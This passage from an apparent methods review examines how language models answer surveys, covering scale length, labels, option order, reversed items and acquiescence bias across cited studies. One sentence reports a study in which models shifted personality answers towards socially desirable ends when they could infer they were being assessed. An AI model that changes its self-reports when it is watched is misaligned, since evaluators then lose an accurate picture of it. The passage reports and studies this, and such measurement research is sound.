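Neither audit tested default mode. Even when the original audit left out the profile, it asked for the answers of a typical Lithuanian employee.

Some evidence suggests that models also favour the middle in default mode. Wightman and colleagues tested whether a model's answers matched a European Social Survey respondent's more closely when the respondent's answers lay nearer the midpoint. Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large matched people with moderate answers much better than people with extreme ones, which suggests that the models' own answers were moderate. This measure is indirect because it does not give the share of the models' answers at the ends of the scale, and even random answers would match moderate people somewhat better.

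Models can give extreme ratings on moral questions. Without a persona, Claude and GPT-4o rated the character in the hypocrisy scenarios described earlier close to the bottom of the scale. Models' ratings of themselves can also move away from the middle. *Probable but Not Valid* cites a 2024 study by Aadesh Salecha and colleagues, which found that models shift their personality answers towards the socially desirable end when they can infer that they are being assessed. So a model that compresses its ratings when given a persona may still use the ends of the scale when it rates its own honesty or kindness.

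A fair comparison of answers with and without a persona needs the same models and the same questions. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, using two small open-weight models, Llama 2 13B and Qwen3 4B, and 31 World Values Survey questions. Personas made little difference on most questions and did not clearly bring the models' answers closer to people's. But agreement with people can stay the same while use of the endpoints changes.

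*The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison across far more models (82 base models and 101 with further training). Each model answered every item in a separate chat, once under a neutral prompt and once under a prompt to simulate a human. Counting the endpoint answers under each prompt would show whether models avoid the ends of the scale only when they imitate people.

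## How do scale length, labels and option order change the answers?

The share of answers at the endpoints or midpoint depends on the scale as well as on the respondent. Suppose a respondent's agreement with a statement is a position on a line from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and the scale cuts that line into equal segments. Someone at 0.85 is in the top fifth of the line, so they choose 5 on a five-point scale. On an eleven-point scale numbered 0 to 10, the top segment starts at about 0.91, so the same person chooses 9, which does not count as an extreme answer. Someone at 0.57 chooses the midpoint on the five-point scale but 6, one point above the midpoint, on the eleven-point scale.

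A respondent who chose at random would produce these values:

| Number of points | 3 | 5 | 11 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint share | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Midpoint share | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Gap between neighbouring points, rescaled to 0–1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Standard deviation, rescaled to 0–1 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

An endpoint share of 0.18 is less than half the 0.40 expected by chance on a five-point scale, but about equal to the share expected by chance on an eleven-point scale.

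How much a longer scale reduces the share of people choosing the top option depends on where their opinions lie. *Designing questionnaires* compares two answer formats in a healthcare survey. On a question about nurses, 80% of respondents chose the best of three worded categories, but only 48% gave a 10 on a scale from 0 to 10. On a question about whether they would return, 73% chose the best of four categories and 67% gave a 10. The second drop is small, probably because most of these respondents were satisfied enough to choose the top of either scale. A model whose answers cluster near the centre gives few top answers, and a longer scale could remove most of them.

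### Why rescaling does not make scales equivalent

Researchers often convert ratings from different scales to a common range from 0 to 1 by subtracting the lowest possible rating and dividing by the width of the scale. A 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 becomes (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.75. This lines up the ends of the scales but not the answers in between. The person at 0.85 gets a rescaled score of 1.00 on the five-point scale and 0.90 on the eleven-point scale, while a person at 0.15 gets 0.00 and 0.10.

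In both cases the shorter scale puts the person further from the centre. These errors may cancel out in a group's average if opinions are spread evenly, but not if most are near one end. They also affect measures of spread. If a model answers on eleven points and people answer on five, the model's rescaled standard deviation will be about a tenth smaller even if both answer at random. A researcher could mistake this for scale compression.

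The equal segments are also a simplification. In the healthcare survey, respondents who chose the same worded category gave at least four different numbers on the 0–10 scale, so no formula can convert a person's category into the number they would have given.

### Are answers less stable on longer scales?

Rupprecht and colleagues tested how stable their nine models' answers were by changing the questions and answer options in ten ways, such as adding typing errors, paraphrasing, and reversing the list of options. They called an answer fully robust if its distribution over 25 repetitions was exactly the same before and after the change. They report that for every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share of fully robust answers fell as the scale got longer, and they therefore recommend shorter scales.

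The effect of scale length varied more across models than this summary suggests. Averaged over the ten changes, the share of fully robust answers fell from 58% on four-point questions to 28% on ten-point questions for Yi-1.5 6B, and from 58% to 34% for Qwen2.5 7B. The two smallest Llama models never gave a fully robust answer on a ten-point question. But the share barely changed for Mistral 7B, and rose from 50% to 74% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 21% to 35% for Llama 3.1 8B.

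These differences are hard to attribute to scale length because the four-point and ten-point questions cover different topics, which may explain some of the gap. The criterion is also stricter on a longer scale. A move from 7 to 8 on a ten-point scale makes an answer non-robust even though it covers only a ninth of the scale's width, while the smallest possible move on a four-point scale covers a third. A model could therefore be equally stable on both scales relative to their width and still fail the test more often on the longer one.

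*Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis by Rebecca Johnson, describes a similar problem with LaMDA and PaLM, two Google models that have since been retired. In 2022, Johnson gave them World Values Survey questions and recorded the probability of each answer option. On ten-point scales, the probabilities were noisy, nearly flat or concentrated at the ends. Johnson therefore merged the ten points into two categories, positive and negative, for both the models and the human respondents. This made the results comparable but discarded all information about strength of opinion.

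### Rating a statement or answering yes or no

Merging a long scale into two categories gives different results from offering only two options. Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, tested this with 210 value statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option". Five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, answered in persona mode, using profiles based on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. The models either rated each statement from 0 ("completely oppose") to 10 ("completely support") or answered yes or no. To compare the formats, the researchers counted ratings above 5 as support and split ratings of exactly 5 at random.

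On this measure, the models supported the statements 74.5% of the time when they gave ratings, but 60.7% of the time when they answered yes or no. The drop did not depend on the word "no", because support was also well below the ratings figure when the models answered with digits (65.7% when 1 meant support and 58.7% when 0 did).

People may respond in the opposite way. Lu and colleagues cite a study of Honduran households in which respondents were 13% more likely to say yes in a two-option format than on a continuous scale. The two studies asked about different things, so the contrast is only weak evidence that a change of format affects models and people differently.

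Lu and colleagues interpret their result as a bias towards negative answers, but a difference in thresholds could produce the same numbers. A respondent who finds a proposal slightly appealing might rate it 6, which counts as support, but say no when the only alternative is to endorse it outright. Value statements have no correct answers to show which format is more accurate.

For this reason the researchers also had the same models judge whether 213 news headlines were positive or negative, using human ratings as the standard. The models' ratings on a six-point scale showed no consistent bias relative to the human ones, but their two-option answers were too negative. The models classed 39.9% of headlines as positive when they gave ratings and 24.6% when they chose between the neutral letters K and L. This supports the idea that the two-option format biases answers, at least for headlines.

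The word "no" did affect the answers in this second task. When the question was "is this headline negative?", so that "no" meant positive, the share of positive judgements jumped to 59.3%. A researcher could therefore get a share well above or well below the one from ratings, depending on how the yes–no question was phrased.

### Numbering, range and sign

Moving from a rating to a yes–no question changes several things at once, so Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, are useful because they changed one feature of the scale at a time. Their five models, all from 2026 and including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, scored texts rather than describing themselves. The results therefore concern how models put a judgement on a scale, and the effects may be larger or smaller in questionnaires.

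The models rated the political leaning of 1,700 news sentences, the sentiment of 5,000 film reviews and the toxicity of 5,000 online comments. The researchers used 16 scales that combined three features:

- **Format:** whole numbers only, or any number within the range.
- **Range:** 3, 5, 11 or 21 points.
- **Sign:** numbers centred on zero, such as −5 to +5, or no negative numbers, such as 0 to 10.

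The study then compared each model's scores for the same text on pairs of scales that differed in only one feature. After rescaling the scores to 0–1, it measured the average shift and the percentage of texts that moved between the lower, middle and upper thirds of the scale.

| Feature changed | Average shift on a 0–1 scale | Texts that changed category |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.098 | 19.2% |
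| Range | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Sign | 0.085 | 20.3% |

A shift of about 0.1 corresponds to about 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 5. This shift is an average of absolute differences. The mean score over many texts may move much less, because upward and downward shifts can cancel out.

Rounding accounts for part of these shifts. Suppose a model judges a text to be 0.3 on the 0–1 range. The nearest answer on a five-point scale is 0.25, which is in the lower third of the range, but on a three-point scale it is 0.5, which is in the middle third. The text changes category although the judgement is the same. If judgements were spread evenly, rounding would move them by an average of 0.125 on a three-point scale and about 0.01 on a 21-point scale.

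Jo and colleagues found that switching between whole numbers and decimals moved scores by 0.146 on three-point scales and by 0.078 on 21-point scales. Rounding could explain most of the first shift but hardly any of the second. Changing the range moved scores by 0.128 when the models had to use whole numbers and by 0.068 when they could use decimals. The models therefore react to the scale itself, but the headline figures overstate how much. Some of the remaining shift may also be variation between runs, because the models chose their answers partly at random.

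Detailed scoring criteria barely changed how sensitive the models were to the scale's range. In the three open-weight models, more step-by-step reasoning reduced the average shift by at most 0.016. With more reasoning, one of them, Qwen3.8 27B, changed the category of more texts when the range changed.

The best scale length varied by task. On whole-number scales, agreement with the political labels was highest with three points and lowest with 21. For film reviews, three-point scales gave the weakest correlation with human ratings. The political labels had only three categories, while the film ratings were averages over many people, so the best length may depend on how fine-grained the comparison data are.

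#### Negative numbers

The type of judgement mattered more than the choice of model. Between 29% and 40% of the comments rated for toxicity changed category, depending on which feature of the scale changed, compared with 13% to 15% of the news sentences and 8% to 10% of the film reviews. Toxicity ratings changed most when the scale gained or lost negative numbers. When decimals were allowed, the models put 47% to 52% of comments in the upper third of scales with negative numbers, but only 12% to 22% in the upper third of scales without them.

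Jo and colleagues suggest that the models treated 0 as "not toxic" even when the scale started below it. On a scale from −5 to +5, a harmless comment would then get a 0, which becomes 0.5 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and a mildly toxic one would get a 2, which becomes 0.7 and falls in the upper third. The problem does not arise for political leaning or sentiment, where zero is a natural neutral point between two opposites, whereas toxicity runs from none to a lot.

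People show a similar effect. In a 1991 study by the psychologist Norbert Schwarz and colleagues, summarised by Jo and colleagues, respondents used the lower half of a scale less often when it was numbered from −5 to +5 than when it was numbered from 0 to 10, although the words at the ends were the same. The negative numbers led them to read the low end as the opposite of the quality in question rather than its absence. A 2007 study by Roger Tourangeau and colleagues also found that answers shifted towards the positive end when a seven-point scale ran from −3 to +3 instead of 1 to 7. However, *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality*, a literature review, cites both of these studies and one that found no effect.

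None of this work tests negative numbers on scales that models use to describe themselves, but the toxicity result suggests where they might cause trouble. Zero fits the midpoint of a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" because the two ends are opposites. The PVQ scale is more like a toxicity scale, since it runs from no likeness to strong likeness. If "not like me at all" were numbered −3, a model might give 0 to a portrait that does not resemble it and so appear to hold the portrait's value moderately.

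### The wording of the labels

Models can also favour particular words. In tests, LaMDA and PaLM consistently gave "somewhat important" a higher probability than "moderately important", although the two mean nearly the same. Whatever the question, they gave low probabilities, sometimes close to zero, to labels containing "rather". They also favoured strongly positive labels such as "very important".

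The dislike of "rather" is awkward because "rather important" is one of the standard answers in the World Values Survey. A made-up example shows what it could do to the results. Suppose a model that was indifferent to wording would give these probabilities to the four answers:

| | Very important (4) | Rather important (3) | Not very important (2) | Not at all important (1) | Mean | Endpoint share |
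|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dislike of "rather" | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3.25 | 0.55 |
| "Rather" reduced to 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 3.34 | 0.75 |

In the second row, the probability lost by "rather important" goes to the other answers in proportion to their original probabilities. The mean hardly changes, but the endpoint share rises from 0.55 to 0.75, so one adverb makes the model look like an extreme responder.

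*Measuring the Machine* gives no figures for the preference between "somewhat" and "moderately", so its size is unknown. Correcting for the models' default preferences roughly halved the probability PaLM gave to "very important" on a question about religion, which gives some indication of how much wording mattered. But according to the thesis, the correction also drew on human survey answers, so the reduction doesn't measure the effect of wording alone.

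Another reason the finding may not apply to current questionnaires is that most recent studies ask the model for a digit and use words only to explain what each digit means. Johnson measured the probability of the words themselves, and a common phrase is likely to be more probable than a rare one in almost any context. When the model answers with a digit, a preference for certain phrases could be weaker, and a preference for certain digits could take its place. A researcher could test whether the wording still matters by giving a current model the same scale with "somewhat" in one version and "moderately" in the other.

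#### Labelling every point or only the ends

Some scales, such as the PVQ, label every point with words, while others label only the ends and number the rest. The healthcare survey gives a rough idea of how the choice between words and numbers affects people's answers. The worded scales drew more top answers than the 0–10 scale, but they also had fewer options, which may explain the gap. In the closest comparison, between the four worded categories and the 0–10 scale, the difference was 6 percentage points on the question about returning and 5 points on one about quality (57% against 52%).

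The format comparison by Jo and colleagues comes closest to testing how labels between the middle and the ends of a scale affect models' answers. Their whole-number scales with more than three points described these levels with words such as "slightly" or "strongly", while their decimal scales described only the two ends and the middle. But the two formats also differed in whether they allowed decimals, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the extra words from the effect of rounding.

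None of the studies discussed here isolates the effect of labelling every point in a questionnaire that models answer about themselves or as simulated people. An experiment could do this by keeping the items, the number of points and the digits the same, and only adding or removing the labels between the ends. The result would matter for comparisons between instruments. If models keep to labelled points, for example, an eleven-point scale with labels only at its ends and middle would produce more answers at those three points than a fully labelled one.

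### Three ways to reverse a scale

Researchers test for order effects by reversing the scale, but this can mean three different things. They can reverse the list while each number keeps its words, reverse the numbers while the words stay in place, or reverse both. The four answers about importance illustrate the difference:

| Version | Options in the order the model receives them | Position of "very important" | Number of "very important" |
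|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 = very, 2 = rather, 3 = not very, 4 = not at all | First | 1 |
| List reversed | 4 = not at all, 3 = not very, 2 = rather, 1 = very | Last | 1 |
| Numbers reversed | 4 = very, 3 = rather, 2 = not very, 1 = not at all | First | 4 |
| Both reversed | 1 = not at all, 2 = not very, 3 = rather, 4 = very | Last | 4 |

A model that favours the last option will choose "very important" more often when the list is reversed, but not when only the numbers are reversed. If a model favours high numbers instead, reversing the numbers will have this effect, but reversing only the list will not. Reversing both will change the answers of either model, so that test alone cannot show which preference the model has. A model that responds only to the meaning of the options will give the same answer in the original and all three reversed versions.

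#### Evidence of a pull towards the end of the list

When Rupprecht and colleagues reversed the answer options, all nine models chose the originally first option more often once it came last. The increase ranged from 5% to more than 2,000%, with the largest in Llama 3.1 8B. An increase that large is possible only because the model had rarely chosen that option in the original order, in at most about 5% of its 1,550 answers to that version.

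The researchers call this recency bias, a tendency to favour the last option presented. In survey research, people show this bias mainly when questions are read aloud to them, and they tend to favour early options when they read the options themselves. The models received the options as text, but their answers were more like those of people who hear the options.

Reversing the list also moved "don't know" from last to first, which complicates this interpretation. The share of answers that were "don't know" or unusable fell from 40% to 8% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 19% to 2% for Llama 3.1 8B. This fits a preference for late options, but it also means that some of the extra answers on the scale replaced "don't know" or unusable ones.

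The paper also describes the reversal in two different ways. Its worked example reverses only the order of the options, so "very important" keeps the number 1. Its general description moves "very important" from 1 to 5, which reverses both the order and the number attached to each option. If the models received the version in the example, the result is an effect of position, but if they received the other version, a preference for high numbers could also have contributed.

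Order also did not affect every question. After the reversal, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave exactly the same distribution of answers on 69% of the questions and Mistral 7B on 68%, while Llama 3.2 1B did so on none.

#### How large is the effect on scores?

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) measured how reversing the answer scale affects average scores. The researchers used Phi-3-mini, a small model, to simulate ten groups of people, such as Germans, women and conservatives, on World Values Survey questions. In one version, the prompt told the model which group to represent. The other version, OpinionGPT, had additional training on posts from internet forums associated with each group. The researchers reversed the scale in half of the runs, then converted those answers back to the original direction and rescaled all answers to 0–1.

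Flipping the scale lowered the average by about 0.20, which is 0.8 points on a five-point scale. If order had no effect, the average would have stayed the same. With persona prompts, for example, the simulated Germans averaged 0.48 with the original order and 0.27 with the flipped one. The drop is consistent with a preference for later options.

The order of the options changed these averages far more than the persona did. With persona prompts and the original order, the ten groups' averages all lay between 0.44 and about 0.50. Giving one group the original scale and another the flipped one would produce a difference about three times as large as the largest one between groups. The personas may still have affected answers to individual questions, since averaging over so many different questions hides disagreements on each one.

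Williams and colleagues note that model size may explain the size of the effect. They do not print the flipped prompt, so it is unclear whether they reversed the list, the numbers or both.

Two other studies clearly reversed both the order and the numbering of the answers. In *R.U.Psycho?*, Schelb, Garcia and colleagues (2025) gave three models the Beck Depression Inventory, which has 21 questions with four answers each, numbered from 0 to 3. The last and highest-numbered answer is the most depressed one in the standard version, but was the least depressed in the reversed version. After conversion to the original scoring, the reversal moved GPT-4o mini and a Llama model into a lower severity category and slightly raised the score of a Qwen model. The personas consisted only of a title and a surname, so the standard scores are weak evidence about any particular kind of person, but the change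 between versions shows that the answer format alone can alter a clinical classification.

In the other reversal, by Lu and colleagues, support for the value statements fell from 65.7% to 58.7% when "support" moved from the second option, numbered 1, to the first option, numbered 0. The researchers treat this as a test of whether models prefer the digit 1, and their statistical model found no clear preference. Because the position of "support" changed along with its number, even a clear result could have been due to either the digit or the position.

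In all of these results except the Qwen model's small rise on the depression inventory, models chose an answer more often when it moved to the end of the list, to a higher number, or both. None of the studies reports reversing only the numbers, which is needed to separate the effect of the number from that of the position. Most of the models are also old or small, and the strength of the effect in the models of late 2026 is unknown.

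#### The two numberings of the Schwartz scale

The distinction matters in practice because two forms of the Schwartz questionnaire number their answers in opposite directions. "Very much like me" is 1 on the 21-item form in the European Social Survey and 6 on the 57-item PVQ. Both forms list the answers from 1 to 6, so switching forms reverses the order of the labels as well as the number attached to each.

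Flipping the codes before scoring corrects what the numbers mean, but it doesn't remove any effect the format had on the answers. A model that favours late or high-numbered options will therefore still seem to rate every value as more important on the 57-item form than on the European Social Survey form.

The European Social Survey numbering also conflicts with a common recommendation for human surveys, given in the review of response scales, that numbers should reinforce the meaning of the words. On this form, the strongest likeness has the lowest number. If a model ignored the labels and used higher numbers for more of the quality, its answers would be completely reversed, and its strongest values would appear to be its weakest. A mild preference for late options would instead shift the value profile in one direction.

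The results for Phi-3-mini suggest how large the milder effect could be. A shift of 0.20 on a 0–1 scale equals one point on a six-point scale, the distance between "somewhat like me" and "like me". If a model's answers shifted as much as Phi-3-mini's did, a gap that large between its scores on the 57-item PVQ and human scores from the European Social Survey could come entirely from the direction of the scale.

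## Why do models contradict themselves on reversed items?

A model that gives a 5 to both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" contradicts itself. The cause could be a bias towards high numbers or misresponse, where the model misreads the reversed item. Most of the evidence points to bias when models answer as themselves. When they answer as simulated people, a few models clearly misread reversed items, while many others stay so close to the midpoint that their ratings barely differ between reversed and regular items.

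### Separating the trait from the bias

Meyer and colleagues treat every answer as a sum:

**answer = midpoint + keying × (trait − midpoint) + bias + noise**

Keying is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The trait is the respondent's true level on the answer scale, where 3 is neutral if the scale has five points. The bias is the number of points a respondent adds to every answer, whatever the item says. A respondent who leans towards the low end has a negative bias. Noise varies from item to item and averages out over many items.

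Putting the two keying values into the formula gives the average answer to each kind of item:

- forward mean = trait + bias
- reverse mean = 2 × midpoint − trait + bias

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait. This gives an estimate of each:

- trait = midpoint + ½ × (forward mean − reverse mean)
- bias = ½ × (forward mean + reverse mean) − midpoint

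Suppose a model answers four forward-keyed items on neuroticism with 4, 5, 4 and 4, and four reverse-keyed ones with 3, 4, 3 and 4. The means are 4.25 and 3.5. Adding half their difference to the midpoint of 3 gives a trait score of 3.375, slightly above neutral. The average of the two means is 3.875, which is 0.875 above the midpoint, so the model's bias adds almost a full point to each answer.

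A questionnaire with only the forward items would give this model a neuroticism score of 4.25 and make it look anxious. One with only the reversed items would give it 6 − 3.5 = 2.5 after recoding and make it look fairly calm. The two scores differ by 1.75, which is twice the bias. Their average, 3.375, is the estimated trait, so balanced keying protects a score from this kind of bias.

The formula can go wrong in two ways. First, it puts no limit on answers, while a real scale ends at 5. A respondent with a trait of 4.5 and a bias of 1 would average 5.5 on forward items under the formula but can give at most 5, so the method would estimate a trait of 4.25 and a bias of 0.75. Second, the formula assumes that forward and reversed items are equally easy to agree with. If the reversed items are milder, every respondent will seem to have a positive bias. This second problem doesn't affect comparisons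 between respondents who answered the same items, because it shifts all their estimates by the same amount.

### Early evidence

Researchers noticed the contradictions soon after they began giving personality tests to chatbots. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave a 50-item test to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 and compared the answers with those of about a million people who had taken it online. They defined agree bias as a respondent's score on the forward items minus their recoded score on the reversed items. This is twice the bias in the formula above, so it would be 1.75 for the model in the worked example.

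The agree bias was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for the other two models, while people averaged close to zero. In the formula, this adds 0.3 points to each of GPT-4's answers and 0.75 to each of the others'. GPT-4's bias was higher than that of 89% of people, which is not statistically significant. Because all three models leaned towards agreement, acquiescence was a natural explanation at the time. However, results from three 2023 models are weak evidence about current ones, and a much larger comparison has since shown that the bias can be towards either agreement or disagreement.

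### The comparison of 56 models with 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues used the 300-item personality inventory described earlier, in which 40% to 60% of the items on each trait are reverse-keyed. They tested 56 models, of which 46 were open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and 10 were proprietary, including Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini models. All the models answered in default mode at temperature zero. The human answers came from an existing archive of responses from 20,993 people.

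The main test was the correlation between respondents' forward and reverse means. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward means will have low reverse means, so the correlation will be negative. If they differ mainly in bias, both means will rise and fall together, so it will be positive.

| Trait | All 56 models | 51 models that varied their answers | People |
|---|---|---|---|
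| Openness | +0.73 | +0.63 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | +0.57 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | +0.74 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | +0.55 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | +0.59 | −0.82 |

The middle column leaves out five models that gave the same answer to all 300 items. Four were small, but the fifth, TildeOpen, has 30 billion parameters. Excluding them weakens the correlations without changing their direction. The correlations were also positive but weaker among the ten proprietary models, which are too few for a firm estimate.

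From these correlations, Meyer and colleagues calculate that bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the systematic variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% between people. If trait and bias are independent, the share due to bias is (1 + correlation) / 2, so a correlation of +0.68 gives 84% and one of −0.82 gives 9%. The percentages therefore add no evidence beyond the correlations. Without the five constant responders, the same formula gives about 78% to 87% for models.

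These percentages describe differences between models, not what makes up any one answer. If all 56 models had the same personality, bias would account for 100% of the systematic variation even if the bias were tiny. This explains part of the contrast with people, because the models' estimated traits vary so little.

#### Do better models have less bias?

The size of the bias is less dramatic, at least for the strongest models. The proprietary models were typically no more biased than the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, about twice as biased on openness and extraversion, and somewhere in between on neuroticism.

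Meyer and colleagues still place even the most capable models outside the human range. They argue that noise inflates the estimates for individual people, and that all groups of models look more biased when compared with the average human. But averaging thousands of people also cancels out real biases, because some people lean towards the high end and others towards the low end. Comparing models with individuals is fairer on this point, and it puts the proprietary models' bias close to that of people on some traits and clearly above it on others.

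Among the open-weight models, the size of the bias correlated only weakly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. The correlations ranged from −0.14 to −0.25, depending on the trait, and none was statistically significant. These results give little reason to expect that switching from a small open model to a larger one would eliminate the contradictions.

### Why biased answers can look reliable

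Psychologists usually check a scale by testing whether its items correlate with each other. They measure this internal consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when the correlations are strong, and they generally want a value of at least 0.7 or 0.8. Items can correlate because they measure the same trait, but also because the same bias affects the answers to all of them.

To see which of the two was responsible, Meyer and colleagues added 24 instruments on risk-taking, including questionnaires and tasks such as choosing between lotteries. In a choice task, the equivalent of reverse keying is to label the risky option A in some problems and B in others. In the resulting set of 29 instruments, the share of reversed items ranged from zero to half.

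The share of reversed items in an instrument predicted models' internal consistency almost perfectly, with a correlation of −0.95. On instruments with few or no reversed items, the average correlation between items was 0.61 and alpha ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation fell to about zero, and alpha was as low as −0.52 on one task. People's consistency also fell as the share of reversed items rose, but the correlation was much weaker (−0.41), and their consistency stayed well above zero on balanced instruments.

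Suppose models differ only in bias, and a scale has five forward-keyed and five reversed items. After recoding, a model with a positive bias has high scores on the forward items and low scores on the reversed ones. Pairs of items with the same keying then correlate positively, and pairs with opposite keying correlate negatively. Of the 45 pairs, 20 have the same keying and 25 have opposite keying, so the correlations nearly cancel out and their average falls just below zero. If all ten items were forward-keyed, all 45 pairs would correlate positively, and the scale would appear highly reliable.

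High internal consistency on a questionnaire with no reversed items, such as the PVQ, is weak evidence that a model's answers reflect its values, because response bias alone could produce it.

#### Checks on the result

The 29 instruments differ in topic and format as well as in keying, so something other than keying could explain the correlation of −0.95. Several checks make this less likely. Meyer and colleagues varied whether the model saw earlier items, whether they read its written answer or its probabilities, and whether they reversed the answer options. Across ten conditions, the correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95. It also differed by no more than 0.09 between models below and above 7.5 billion parameters. They ran these variations only on open-weight models, so we don't know whether the result would hold for proprietary ones.

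Trouble with negating words explains little of the result, although reversed items often contain words such as "not" or "never", which language models handle unreliably. When the researchers dropped the reversed items with negations from the personality inventory, the correlations in the table above changed by between −0.03 and +0.08. In the study's impulsiveness questionnaire, only one of the 30 items contained an explicit negation. A model could still miss a reversal expressed by an opposite, as in "I keep my cool".

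### Acquiescence or misresponse?

The formula cannot separate acquiescence from misresponse on a single trait. A model with a neuroticism of 4 that treats reversed items as forward ones answers 4 to both kinds, so the formula gives it a trait of 3 and a bias of +1. A neutral model that adds one point to every answer also answers 4 to both kinds and gets the same estimates.

Misresponse can even produce a negative bias. A calm model with a neuroticism of 2 that misses the reversals would answer 2 throughout, for an apparent bias of −1. Meyer and colleagues found that some models leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end. This rules out a general tendency to agree but would be compatible with misresponse.

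Comparing several traits helps distinguish missed reversals from directional bias. A model that rates itself as agreeable and calm but misses reversals would seem to have a positive bias on agreeableness, where its answers are high, and a negative one on neuroticism, where they are low. A model with a true directional bias would lean the same way on both. According to Meyer and colleagues, each model's bias was stable in direction and size, especially within one inventory, which favours directional bias as the main explanation. The bias was less stable between questionnaires and choice tasks, so a bias measured on one instrument may not carry over to a very different one.

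#### Evidence from simulated employees

The Lithuanian audits, in which models answered work questionnaires as real employees, allow a more direct test. Of the 33 items on attitudes to change and engagement with change, 13 are reverse-keyed, and the employees' own answers show how people respond to each kind. Since the employees mostly agreed with the forward items and disagreed with the reversed ones, three habits would leave different traces:

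- **Acquiescence** raises the answers to both kinds of item.
- **Misresponse** raises the answers to reversed items and leaves the others alone.
- **Scale compression** lowers the answers to forward items and raises those to reversed items, because both move towards the midpoint.

*Probable but Not Valid* reports how far models' answers shift from people's on each kind of item. It also reports the average of these shifts, the balanced acquiescence index, which measures the same bias as the formula. The unit is the standard deviation of that index among people.

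| Respondents | Forward items | Reversed items | Average shift | Keying gap | Closest pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | – |
| Solar Decide Flash | +3.41 | +3.68 | +3.54 | 1.05 | Acquiescence |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | −0.85 | +6.20 | +2.68 | 0.21 | Misresponse |
| Kev 4B | +0.18 | +2.95 | +1.57 | 0.96 | Misresponse |
| Median of 47 ordinary models | −1.20 | +1.40 | +0.21 | 1.20 | Compression |
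| gpt-5.4-mini | +0.35 | +0.07 | +0.21 | 1.51 | Close to people |

Microsoft-Decision-1, a decision model, is the clearest case of misresponse. It answered most reversed items as if they were positive statements about change. For "I usually resist new ideas", its average answer was 3.86, while people averaged 1.86 and gpt-5.4-mini 1.97. It was also the only model whose answers to reversed items were closer to people's when the researchers did not recode them.

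By contrast, Solar Decide Flash, another decision model, agreed far more than people did with both kinds of item, as an acquiescent respondent would.

The median ordinary model fits neither description, because its average shift is small and its answers to forward and reversed items move towards the middle by similar amounts. Its weaker contrast between the two may therefore have little to do with whether it understands the reversal. A model that reads every item correctly but rarely answers below 2 or above 4 would show the same pattern.

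Reversed items also seem to be harder for decision models. Twelve of the 14 spread their probabilities more evenly over the scale on these items than on forward ones. The difference was largest for GPT-6 Luna, whose uncertainty rose from 0.47 to 0.66 on a measure where 0 is complete certainty and 1 is an even spread. In the original audit, *Plausible but Not Valid* found that ordinary models also reproduced the distribution of people's answers somewhat less well on reversed items, even after it controlled for the questionnaire and item length.

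#### What the keying gap measures

The keying gap in the table is the forward mean minus the reverse mean, before any recoding. In the worked example, it is 4.25 − 3.5 = 0.75. Bias raises both means equally, so it cancels out of the gap. A respondent who answers 4 to everything has a gap of zero, while strong, consistent attitudes produce a large gap.

The first version of the original audit used the gap to measure acquiescence and compared recoded human answers with unrecoded model answers. Together these errors made gpt-5.4-mini look strongly acquiescent, with a shift of 1.29 human standard deviations, compared with 0.21 after correction.

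*Probable but Not Valid* reports that every model had a smaller keying gap than people and concludes that models distinguish less sharply between regular and reversed items. Microsoft-Decision-1's gap of 0.21 is small enough to leave little doubt about that model. The conclusion is less certain for other models, because compression or neutral attitudes would also shrink the gap.

The gap and the separate shifts for forward and reversed items are also inconsistent in places. The answers of gpt-5.4-mini are higher than people's on both kinds of item, and slightly more so on forward items. Its gap should therefore be slightly larger than people's, but the reported gap is smaller. The two measures must use different items or weight them differently. The shifts are more useful because they show which kind of item a model answers differently from people.

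#### Why the audits and the personality study seem to disagree

In the original audit, forward and reversed items correlated negatively in all 31 models tested for it, as they do in people. Meyer and colleagues' personality study found positive correlations. The results are compatible because the audit compared answer sheets from the same model simulating employees with different attitudes, while the personality study compared different models in default mode. In the audit, the model's bias was roughly the same on every sheet, so the attitudes produced most of the variation. In the personality study, the models' biases differed a lot and their traits only a little.

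A model's answers to reversed items can therefore reflect the items' content well enough to distinguish an enthusiastic employee from a reluctant one, but still have a bias that distorts comparisons with another model.

The biases in the audit were mostly small. According to *Plausible but Not Valid*, the models' balanced index averaged 0.24 human standard deviations above people's, and 29 of the 37 models scored higher than people. Individual models ranged from −0.54 for Claude Sonnet 5 to +1.26 for Nova 2 Lite. All six Claude models agreed less than people did and all four GPT-5 models agreed more, so models from the same developer may share a bias.

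### Do models prefer "no"?

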